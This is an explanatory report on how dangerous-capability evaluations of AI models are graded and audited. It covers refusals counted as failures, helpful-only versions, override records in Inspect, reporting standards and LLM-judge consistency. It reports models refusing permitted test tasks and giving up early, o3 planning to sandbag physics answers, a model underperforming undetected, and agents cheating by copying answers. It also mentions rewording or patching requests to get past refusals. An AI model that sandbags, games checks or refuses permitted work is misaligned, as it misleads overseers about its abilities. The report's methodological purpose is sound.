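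When a low score is the reassuring result, an evaluator with a stake in the release gains by leaving the grades alone. Each correct answer wrongly marked as a failure keeps the score low, and the log contains no override for anyone to question. An Anthropic researcher had a reason to look for correct answers among Opus 4.5's failures on CORE-Bench, but a developer's staff have no such commercial reason when they test for dangerous capabilities.

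Reviewing only the failures biases ordinary scores upwards, but it is the cautious choice here because the remaining error overstates the danger. It also adds little to a weak model's score. In the earlier example, a model that solves 20% of the tasks gains only one percentage point.

Overstating the danger can also delay a useful model or lead a developer to block legitimate research questions. But evaluators can correct an overstated score later by reading the attempts marked as passes, while they may discover a missed capability only after someone has used it.

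### A review of 6,390 transcripts

Wynne and Ududec (2025) described how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) searched its own cybersecurity tests for failures that did not reflect a lack of ability. Nine models from two developers, identified by codes such as A1 and B4, had each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts. The tasks, like Cybench's, required finding a flag. An agent could keep submitting flags until it found the right one or reached its token limit.

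The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. They then counted messages and tool calls in all the transcripts, searched for key phrases, and had GPT-4.1 scan the messages in a small subset.

The worst problem involved model B4. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in those transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed this into the tool for submitting flags, so the software treated each apology as a wrong flag. It used that tool around 85 times per attempt across 710 attempts. A check of how often the model used its tools would have missed this, because nearly all of B4's messages contained a tool call.

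Other problems were less obvious. B5's transcripts contained a usage-policy warning in 31% of cases. A1, B2 and B3 often stopped after an initial attempt and declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, or summarised their progress. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to high. The evidence on B4 is strong because the message counts and the phrase search agree. The figures on early stopping are rougher because they come from GPT-4.1's labels, which the researchers only spot-checked.

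UK AISI could not tell how many more tasks B4 would have solved without the refusals. It counted a task as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so the effect depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt. It will solve the task at least once 65% of the time, or 52% if it refuses three of the ten attempts at random. If it instead refuses all ten attempts at certain tasks, those tasks count as unsolved even if it could easily have solved them.

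### What a refusal shows

A refusal shows how a model responds to a particular request under particular safeguards, but gives little evidence of whether the model could do the task. Someone may get past the refusal by rewording the request, or remove it by training the model further. The developer may also give trusted customers a version with fewer restrictions. Kirgis and colleagues list refusals scored as failures among the reasons a score can understate an agent's ability.

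The refusal is still relevant to safety. If an evaluation measures what an ordinary user can get from the released product, a low score due to refusals is accurate. But that score supports a claim about safeguards, not the claim that the model lacks the ability, and evaluators need to test safeguards by having people try to defeat them.

Some refusals are also hard to find in the results. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on a test called Agents' Last Exam, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log event, so an evaluator who read only the responses could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of Fable 5 scores for its own benchmarks, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

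### Spurious failures and real ones

METR (2024) proposed a way to sort failures in its guidelines for elicitation, which is the work of getting the best performance out of a model. The guidelines aim to measure what a model could do with a moderate amount of further improvement, because people may retrain a stolen or openly released model, or give it better tools. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

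| Kind of failure | Examples | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An ethical refusal, a wrong automatic grade, a bug that cuts off the instructions | Fix the fault and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept | Try to improve the model on separate practice tasks, then let failures in the final test stand |
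| Tradeoff | Checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks and let the remaining failures stand |

A spurious failure has a simple fix that works on almost any task. For failures that come from a model's habits, METR adds that an attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct the mistake, and that it should recur in the same direction. A model that always underestimates a task's difficulty would qualify, but not one that sometimes overestimates it.

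These rules are more generous than those for ordinary benchmarks. BixBench3 did not correct Opus 5's format errors, but METR lists failure to follow simple formatting as spurious. This makes sense when testing for a dangerous capability, because a person misusing the model could correct the column names in a minute.

Counting a crashed run as a success is harder to defend, because the agent never produced the result. The change is acceptable in a dangerous-capability test only if the evaluator presents the new score as an upper bound. A rerun takes more resources but produces evidence about what the agent can do.

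Under the guidelines, evaluators also should not lower the total score through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat, and METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. It advises altering and rerunning a task because of suspicious successes only if there is a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task has become much easier. To exclude a task because the model memorised the solution, evaluators need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations, and not just a surprisingly high score.

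The score still depends on who classifies the failures. In one of UK AISI's transcripts, A1 wrote a long farewell explaining that it could not continue without certain program files. The failure could be spurious, because the model gave up too early, or the model may have accurately described a task it could not do. An evaluator can call the failure real to keep the score low or spurious to justify raising it, depending on which result they hope for. METR acknowledges that misclassified failures can make the final estimate too high or too low. It also described the original guidelines as informed guesses and had not tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected. Rerunning the task with the files confirmed present and an instruction to keep trying would provide better evidence than debating the label.

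### Reporting the lowest and highest possible scores

When evaluators can't tell whether a model could have done the tasks it refused, they can report how much the refusals could change its score. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a threshold of 20%. A model passes 12 tasks, refuses 15 and fails the other 73.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 12 / 100 | 12% |
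| Drop them | 12 / 85 | 14% |
| Count them as successes | 27 / 100 | 27% |

The first two scores are below the threshold and the third is above it, so the test does not show whether the model has crossed the threshold. Dropping the refusals assumes that the model would do equally well on the tasks it refused. If that were true, it would pass about two of the 15 and have only about a one in 2,500 chance of passing the eight it needs to reach 20%. But models refuse some kinds of request more than others. The refused tasks may be the most openly dangerous ones, and those could be easier or harder than the rest.

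The 27% ceiling accounts only for refusals, so the model's true score could be higher if the grader also wrongly rejected some of the 73 other answers. When evaluators can't tell whether an answer was wrongly rejected, they can add it to the ceiling too.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this kind of upper bound. OpenAI uses probes to identify refusals in its biology tests and reports a second score that counts them as successes. These are the four tests it uses to judge whether a model could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat:

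| Test | Raw score | Refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Open-ended protocol questions | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The treatment of refusals changes the verdict only on the tacit-knowledge test, where the adjustment raises the score from 38 correct answers out of 60 to 54. Astra would have needed to answer ten of those 16 extra questions correctly to reach the threshold. OpenAI took the cautious reading, counting this test as above the threshold and treating the model as having high biological capability. Astra was also clearly above the threshold on two other tests.

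An upper bound is a poor way to compare models because it rises whenever a model refuses more questions. A model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores mostly to the model's safety training rather than greater ability.

The same approach works for other disputed grades. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried counting every cheating run as a success and leaving out the seven faulty tasks, which together raised the 50% time horizon from about 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too low to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing, so its conclusion did not depend on how it graded those runs. Leaving out the seven tasks raised the horizons of both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5 by 28%, which is evidence that the faults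 had not hidden an unusual advance in the newer model.

### Running the model without its refusals

The best way to narrow the range is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls such versions "railfree" or "helpful-only". They have no external filters and no learned habit of refusing. OpenAI used them in several tests for more severe biological threats, and Anthropic used one to test whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign.

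Sometimes no adjustment to the ordinary scores can replace testing a version without safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test of whether an agent can evade companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. All versions with the released product's safeguards refused every request. Counting those refusals as failures would give 0%, counting them as successes would give 100%, and dropping them would leave nothing to score. The railfree version, built on the same underlying model, scored 69.8%.

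SecureBio also found responses that were neither refusals nor full answers. An early version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the evasion. A grader that checked only for help with the original sequence would mark this as a failure, although a user could apply the same advice to a dangerous sequence.

In the 100-task example, the evaluator could first run the helpful-only version on the 15 refused tasks. Eight or more passes would bring the total to at least 20%. Running it on all 100 tasks is better, because safety training may also have made the model give up early on tasks it did not openly refuse. Even then, a score of 17% on 100 tasks has a 95% interval of about 11% to 26%, so the evaluator might need more tasks to be confident that the model is below the threshold.

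An outside evaluator may not have access to a helpful-only version of the model. If the model refuses only some attempts at a task, the evaluator can repeat the task until it has enough attempts without a refusal. If the model always refuses, the evaluator can reword the request or, as METR suggests, patch over the refusal and continue from that point. A success under these conditions shows that the model has the ability, but another refusal doesn't settle whether it does.

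A helpful-only version of a model can be weaker than the ordinary version because the two are trained differently. On one of OpenAI's protein-prediction tests, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is the right choice when the aim is to avoid missing a capability.

Removing refusals also leaves other causes of low scores in place. On a second protein test, which OpenAI is retiring, both Astra and its helpful-only version scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Such a pattern can indicate a faulty test. OpenAI examined transcripts and found that a variable name containing "single_true" had revealed the number of correct answers to some interim versions. That leak should have made the test easier, so it does not explain the 0.0% scores.

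A model may also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. Reviewers could catch this because the model wrote down its plan. They can't rely on written plans with newer models, since OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to.

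METR suggests testing the evaluation procedure with a password-locked model, which developers train to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. Evaluators run their whole procedure without the password and compare the result with the model's unlocked score. If the locked model still scores much lower, the procedure can miss abilities a model has but does not show.

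## Recording and reporting changes so that others can check them

When an evaluator changes grades by hand, readers who see only the new score can't tell whether the changes were fair or generous. To check, they need the old grades, the reason for each change, and a record of which answers the reviewers read. Evaluation software can store much of this as the reviewers work, but the main reporting standards don't clearly require anyone to publish it.

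### What Inspect stores when someone overrides a grade

In the first section's example of ten capital cities, a reviewer upgraded the reply "Paris is the capital of France", and the score rose from 8 to 9 out of 10. In Inspect, the reviewer makes that change with a function called `edit_score`. A good record of it would look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for the Paris reply |
|---|---|
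| Old value | Fail (0) |
| New value | Pass (1) |
| Author | The reviewer's name |
| Reason | Rule 2: the reply names the right city and no other |
| History | 0 from the grader, then 1 from the reviewer |
| Total | 9 out of 10, recalculated after the change |

According to UK AISI's documentation for Inspect, every later change adds an entry to the score's history, so the first reviewer's ruling remains there even if a second reviewer reverses it. Inspect also adds an event to the task's transcript, which readers can see in the log viewer. Anyone can recover the raw score by averaging the first entry in each history.

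The record's usefulness depends on what the reviewer types. The documentation's example gives the reason as "there was a bug in the model grader", which is too vague to be much help, because the same bug may have affected other answers. If the reviewer cites a written rule as the reason, a checker can look for other answers that the rule covers.

A reviewer's choices when editing and saving can leave the record incomplete. Edits change only the copy of the log in the computer's memory until the reviewer saves it. Saving to the same file replaces the version from before the review, while saving under a new name keeps both. A reviewer who makes many edits can switch off the automatic recalculation and run it once at the end, but if they forget to run it, the log will have new grades and an old total. Notes added with an edit replace the grader's notes, which for an LLM judge can include its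 whole written assessment. A checker has to look in the history for the old notes.

### Adding new grades or replacing the old ones

When an evaluator repairs the grader and re-scores the stored answers, Inspect keeps the old grades beside the new ones by default. According to UK AISI, it also writes the results to a new file by default, so the old grades are lost only if the evaluator changes both settings. Changing both saves a little space, but nobody can then see which answers the repair affected, and any earlier overrides are lost with the old grades.

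When both sets of grades are kept, their totals may not be comparable, because the added grader calculates its total with its own formula instead of the original run's. If the original test counted a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeded, and the new grader takes a plain average over attempts, the two totals will differ even if every grade is the same. It is safer to compare the grades task by task first.

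Others can check a changed score only if the evaluator has kept the answers that were graded. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that builds tests for coding agents from the company's own code changes. The researchers later wanted to see how deliberately broken graders would score the same work, but the original runs had not stored the agents' code. They had to run the models again on 56 new tasks, with a newer scaffold and a newer model as the strongest of the four, and got results from all four models on 52 tasks. On that small sample, even the real grader failed the system's own acceptance rule, which requires stronger models to beat weaker ones by at least five points. If the code had been stored, they could have tested the broken graders on the original runs.

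### What the log cannot show

UK AISI warns that whoever writes an Inspect log controls every field in it. The author listed for an edit is whatever name the reviewer typed. Someone can also change a grade before first saving the file, or alter the file with another program, and the history will then show a single entry that looks like the grader's own. The edit history therefore helps honest evaluators document their changes, but it can't reliably reveal dishonest ones.

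Even an accurate log of score changes omits the answers that a reviewer read and left alone. A log with nine upgrades looks the same whether the reviewers read all 80 failures, read the first 12 and stopped, or read every answer in the test. The earlier sections showed that these reviews can lead to very different biases, so the evaluator has to record separately which answers people read. Inspect's tags can mark a log as reviewed, with a name and a reason, but a tag applies to the whole log. A list of the reviewed task numbers, stored in the log's metadata, would record this.

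Readers also can't tell from the log of one run whether there were other runs. An evaluator who runs a test three times and reports only the best result can publish a log with no edits.

An evaluator can publish a hash of the original file, a short string that a program calculates from the file and that changes if anyone alters it. Publishing the hash right after the run, before the review begins, lets the evaluator later prove that the "before" version hasn't changed since. Shahidi and colleagues similarly used a hash to freeze the list of tasks they had set aside and to check at every round that nobody had changed it. A hash can't reveal changes made before its publication, but the identification numbers that model providers give to requests and responses can help detect those. Inspect stores these numbers, and a provider that keeps its own records could use them to confirm that a stored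 answer came from its model. This is less reassuring when the provider is also the developer whose score is in question.

### What the reporting standards ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed requirements on grading in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, if people did the grading, the report should describe who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. If a model did the grading, the report should name the model, describe any modifications to it and the grading process, and state whether anyone compared the model with human graders or other automatic graders.

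A test with overrides falls between these two cases, since a model marked the answers and people then changed some grades. A developer could meet the requirement for automatic grading by reporting that its LLM judge agreed with human graders on 95% of a sample, without mentioning that those graders had replaced nine of the judge's grades with their own. STREAM also asks for results under alternative testing conditions, and a developer could reasonably report the raw and adjusted scores there, but STREAM doesn't ask for both.

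The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers logs more thoroughly in its guide for outside evaluators, which is the network's first best-practice document, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) notes. The network tells evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the LLM judge, along with the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings. It also tells them to check judges against human grades on a representative sample.

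The network's guide comes closest to addressing overrides in its advice on debugging. It says that evaluators who find a problem should document it, consider rerunning the affected part, and record any mitigation. An override is a kind of mitigation, so a conscientious reader would record it, but the guide doesn't specify that the record should keep the old grade or that the report should give both scores. It also recommends reading transcripts of failed runs in particular, so evaluators who follow it may well find more grades to raise than to lower.

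The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published with their study of faulty agent tests, is mainly for people who build tests. Those who follow it give evidence that an LLM judge is accurate and consistent, and describe the flaws they found and how these affect the results. This covers the reasons for an override better than the override itself, which someone else often makes long after publication.

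Official guidance is more general. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, with sections on choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and the international network was still citing the initial draft in July. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of the five tied to legislation. By the network's account, an appendix to its safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Nobody can reproduce an adjusted score without knowing which grades changed, so the reproducibility requirement arguably obliges developers to disclose overrides. But a developer could argue that making the raw score reproducible is enough.

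| Document | What it asks for that bears on grading | Does it cover overrides? |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Details of human graders, or validation of the automatic one | Not expressly |
| International network's guide | Task and judge logs, versions, judge validation, a record of problems and mitigations | Only as a kind of mitigation |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Evidence of the judge's accuracy, and an account of known flaws | Not expressly |
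| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Practices for running tests and for analysing and reporting results | NIST's announcement does not mention them |
| EU code of practice | Validity and reproducibility | Only by implication |

McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write model reports under intense time pressure, and that every extra requirement makes them less likely to follow the standard. That is a possible defense of these omissions, but reporting manual changes would add little work. One more question would cover most cases: if people changed any automatic grades, does the report state which answers they read, how many grades they changed in each direction, and what the score was before?

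### A disclosure for an invented test

Here is how an evaluator might answer that question. The test has 200 tasks, and the automatic grader passed 120 of the model's answers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Test 2.1, grader 1.3 |
| Raw score | 120 of 200 (60.0%) |
| Answers reviewed | All 80 failures, and 40 of the 120 passes chosen at random |
| Reviewers | Two employees of the model's developer, working separately and without seeing the model's name or the automatic grades. A third settled disagreements |
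| Rules | Written before the review. The reviewers added one rule during it and applied it to every answer they had already read |
| Agreement | 113 of 120 answers overall, and 8 of the 12 that led to a change |
| Upgrades | 9. Six answers had more digits than the key, and three used an equivalent name |
| Downgrades | 1. The agent copied the answer from a results file |
| Tasks removed | 2, both graded as failures. Their datasets are no longer online |
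| Score with overrides | 128 of 198 (64.6%) |
| Score after estimating unread errors | 126 of 198 (63.6%) |
| Other models | Not reviewed, so compare them using raw scores only |
| Files | Original log, edited log, list of the 12 changes, and a fingerprint of the original log published before the review |

Nine upgrades and one downgrade turn 120 passes into 128, and removing two tasks leaves 198, so the second score is 64.6%. Of the 4.6 extra points, the overrides account for 4 and removing the tasks accounts for only 0.6, because 120 out of 198 is 60.6%.

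The third score adjusts for likely false passes among the 80 that nobody read. The reviewers found one false pass in the 40 they read, or 2.5%, and the same rate would give two in the other 80. Subtracting two from 128 leaves 126 passes, or 63.6%. This is the random-sample correction described earlier, applied only to the passes because the reviewers had read every failure.

That estimate rests on a single false pass. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for the number of false passes among the 80 unread ones is zero to about 12. The score could therefore be anywhere from 58.6% to 64.6%, even if the reviewers made no mistakes. The lower end is below the raw score, so this review has not shown that the grader was too strict overall. Reading the other 80 passes would show whether it was, and at ten minutes each would take one person about 13 hours.

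The raw score is the right one for comparisons with other models, since nobody has reviewed their answers. Readers can reproduce the 64.6% exactly from the list of changes. The 63.6% is the best estimate of the share of tasks the model solved, but nobody can identify the two answers that account for the difference between it and the 64.6%.

The disclosure reports agreement separately for the answers that led to a change because agreement was much lower on those answers (two-thirds) than overall (94%).

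### How an outsider checks an adjusted score

An outsider can start by checking the published upgrades, downgrades and removals, which should add up to the difference between the raw and adjusted scores. They don't for the December 2025 re-grading of CORE-Bench, where the announced changes would leave one failure instead of the two reported.

A reported percentage can also be impossible for the stated number of tasks. On a test of 198 tasks with one attempt each, 127 passes give 64.1% and 128 give 64.6%, so a reported 64.3% would mean that the score or the number of tasks was wrong. This check works only on small tests, because with more than about a thousand tasks, almost any percentage given to one decimal place matches some whole number of passes.

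The next step is to run the published grader on the stored answers. If the grader is a fixed rule, its grades should differ from the final grades on exactly ten of the 198 remaining tasks, all of them on the list of changes. An eleventh difference could be an unreported override, but it could also come from a different version of the grader or of a library it uses, so the outsider should ask about it before accusing anyone.

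Re-scoring someone else's log in UK AISI's Inspect carries a security risk because it runs the code that the log names. Reading the log or recalculating its totals does not run that code. An auditor who wants to re-score has to decide whether to trust the code while still checking whether the log can be trusted. The safest approach is to download the grader from its published source and run it on an isolated computer.

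Rerunning the automated grader can confirm which grades people changed, but not whether the changes were right. To check that, new graders have to grade the answers again without knowing the first reviewers' rulings. They should be given all ten overrides, mixed with failures that the reviewers left alone and passes that nobody read. If they accept only six of the nine upgrades, the score falls from 64.6% to 63.1%. Reporting the disagreement in percentage points helps readers judge whether it matters.

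A random sample is a poor way to find a few particular mistakes. Suppose five of the 198 final grades are wrong. A random sample of 50 has about a 77% chance of including at least one of them, but only about a 0.1% chance of including all five.

### How far LLM judges repeat themselves

The second step of that audit is harder when the grader is an LLM judge, because the judge may score the same answer differently when rerun.

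Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, measured how often this happens. In their test, an agent receives a scientific paper and has to carry out a follow-up study that one of the paper's authors proposed. A judge then answers a long list of questions about the result, such as whether its numbers match the experiment's logs. Two judges each graded the same 52 submissions four times.

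| Same result in all four gradings | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Whether the work passed the integrity check | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Answers to individual questions about the research | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Answers to individual questions about integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on individual questions but much less consistent on the overall grade. A submission passes a check only if it passes every question in it, so one changed answer can reverse the result. The change makes no difference if the submission also fails other questions, which seems to have been more common with GPT-6 Astra. Consistency on single questions is therefore a poor predictor of how repeatable a pass/fail grade will be.

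The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to grade each submission four times and took the majority answer to each question, counting ties as failures. This should make the published results more repeatable than any single grading, but it costs four times as much and can't remove errors that the model makes every time.

Benchmark Factory gives a second measurement, on two sets of coding tasks, one of 105 and one of 150. Shahidi and colleagues ran every setup three times. Up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs, probably because both the agents' work and the judging varied. When GPT-5.5 graded the work a second time, its two rounds of grades agreed at 0.81 on Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does.

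Changing the judge had a larger effect. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the agents in the same order as GPT-5.5 but scored them about 11.5 points higher, more than twice the effect of all the overrides and removals in the invented disclosure. Two reports on the same answers could differ by that much without any human intervention, so a report that lists every override but doesn't name the judge leaves out the more important fact. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that evaluators must reset the pass mark whenever they change the judge.

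A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still repeat the same mistakes. On the main Benchmark Factory tests, three engineers rated 58 verdicts by the judge, GPT-5.5, and considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the judge failed an answer for lacking details, such as particular values, that the task description had left out. Grading those answers again would probably produce the same errors. The engineers had read the judge's reasoning before rating its verdicts, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

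### When an unreported override stays hidden

Suppose the developer in the invented example had reported 129 passes out of 200 as the raw score without disclosing its nine upgrades. If the grader is a fixed rule and the answers are public, anyone who runs it will get 120 passes and can find the nine upgraded answers in minutes.

With an LLM judge, the same nine upgrades could easily escape notice. If a judge has a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 with itself and passes about 60% of answers, around 9% of its grades will change on a second grading. On 200 tasks, that is about 18 changes without any manual edits, and nine hidden upgrades would bring the total to about 27.

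The direction of the changes gives a better clue. A judge's random changes should go up about as often as down, while overrides that raise the score all go the same way. The outsider would expect to find about 18 answers with a higher published grade than the new one, and nine with a lower one. Chance alone produces a split at least that uneven, in that direction, about 6% of the time, so this result would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove anything. The comparison fails if the provider has updated or withdrawn the judge since the original run.

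Publishing the judge's original output avoids the problem. The outsider can then compare each verdict with the published grade without running the judge. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input, instructions and decision because grading is itself a source of variation. A dishonest evaluator could still rewrite the judge's output, but would have to produce a believable assessment for every changed answer.

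Some changes would survive all these checks:

- An evaluator can write the override into the grader as a special case, for example by adding "blue" to the accepted answers for a single task. Running the published grader will then reproduce the adjusted score exactly. Comparing the grader with an earlier version would reveal the change.
- An evaluator can alter a stored answer so that the grader passes it. Only a fingerprint from before the change, or the provider's own records, would expose this.
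- An evaluator can discard a bad run and publish a better one. If the evaluator announced the number of runs in advance, a missing one would at least be noticeable.
- An evaluator who benefits from a low score can leave false fails uncorrected, as the previous section described. Only grading the failures again would reveal them.

The last case is a good reason to disclose how many failures people read. If a developer reports reading all 80 and changing none, an outside grader can test that claim.

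### Publishing the logs without giving away the test

All these checks are faster when the logs are public. Kirgis and colleagues argue that developers should be expected to release the logs of their own evaluations, with some limits on access, because the public currently has to accept the results without evidence. SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench already release logs with their scores.

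The main argument against publishing logs is that they reveal the test's contents. A log holds the question, the answer key and often a complete working solution. Once it is online, later models can learn it in training or find it through a search, as GPT-5 did when it downloaded Cybench solutions. The evaluator could remove the answers before publishing, but readers need the answer and the key to check an override.

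Some logs contain material that nobody should publish. Transcripts from tests of biological or chemical capabilities may include dangerous instructions, and other logs include personal information or a company's private code. The Benchmark Factory tasks are valuable partly because they come from code that public models are unlikely to have seen, and publishing the agents' work would reveal much of that code. Published instructions for an LLM judge could also help a developer train a model specifically to get high scores from that judge.

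The objection is strongest for private tests, which a careless release of logs could ruin. Releasing logs reveals little that models can't already find when the tasks and solutions have been public for years, as with SWE-bench Verified.

Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymising the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. McCaslin and colleagues similarly suggest that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

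For overrides, the public part could contain everything in the invented disclosure except the logs, with the reasons worded to avoid revealing answers. A reason such as "more digits than the key" is safe to publish for almost any test. The independent evaluator would receive and check the full logs, then state specifically what it did and found. For example, it could report that it ran the grader on all 200 answers, found ten differences that were all on the list, and regraded 60 answers without seeing the first rulings. A statement that it "reviewed the methodology" would be much less useful.

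One drawback of controlled access is that fewer people will look at the transcripts. CAISI learned only from other evaluators' posted transcripts that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access. An auditor with a fixed list of checks might never have noticed this. The developer may also choose the auditor, and can stop inviting one that finds too many problems.

Evaluators can get some of the benefit of public logs while exposing only a small part of the test. They can publish the complete logs for a random tenth of the tasks and replace those tasks in the next version. In the invented example, that would be 20 tasks, including about one of the ten overrides. That is far too few to audit the overrides, but outsiders could see how the grader, the instructions and the reviewers' rules work in practice. After retiring the test, the evaluator has much less reason to keep the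 remaining logs secret and can release them once anything private or dangerous is removed.
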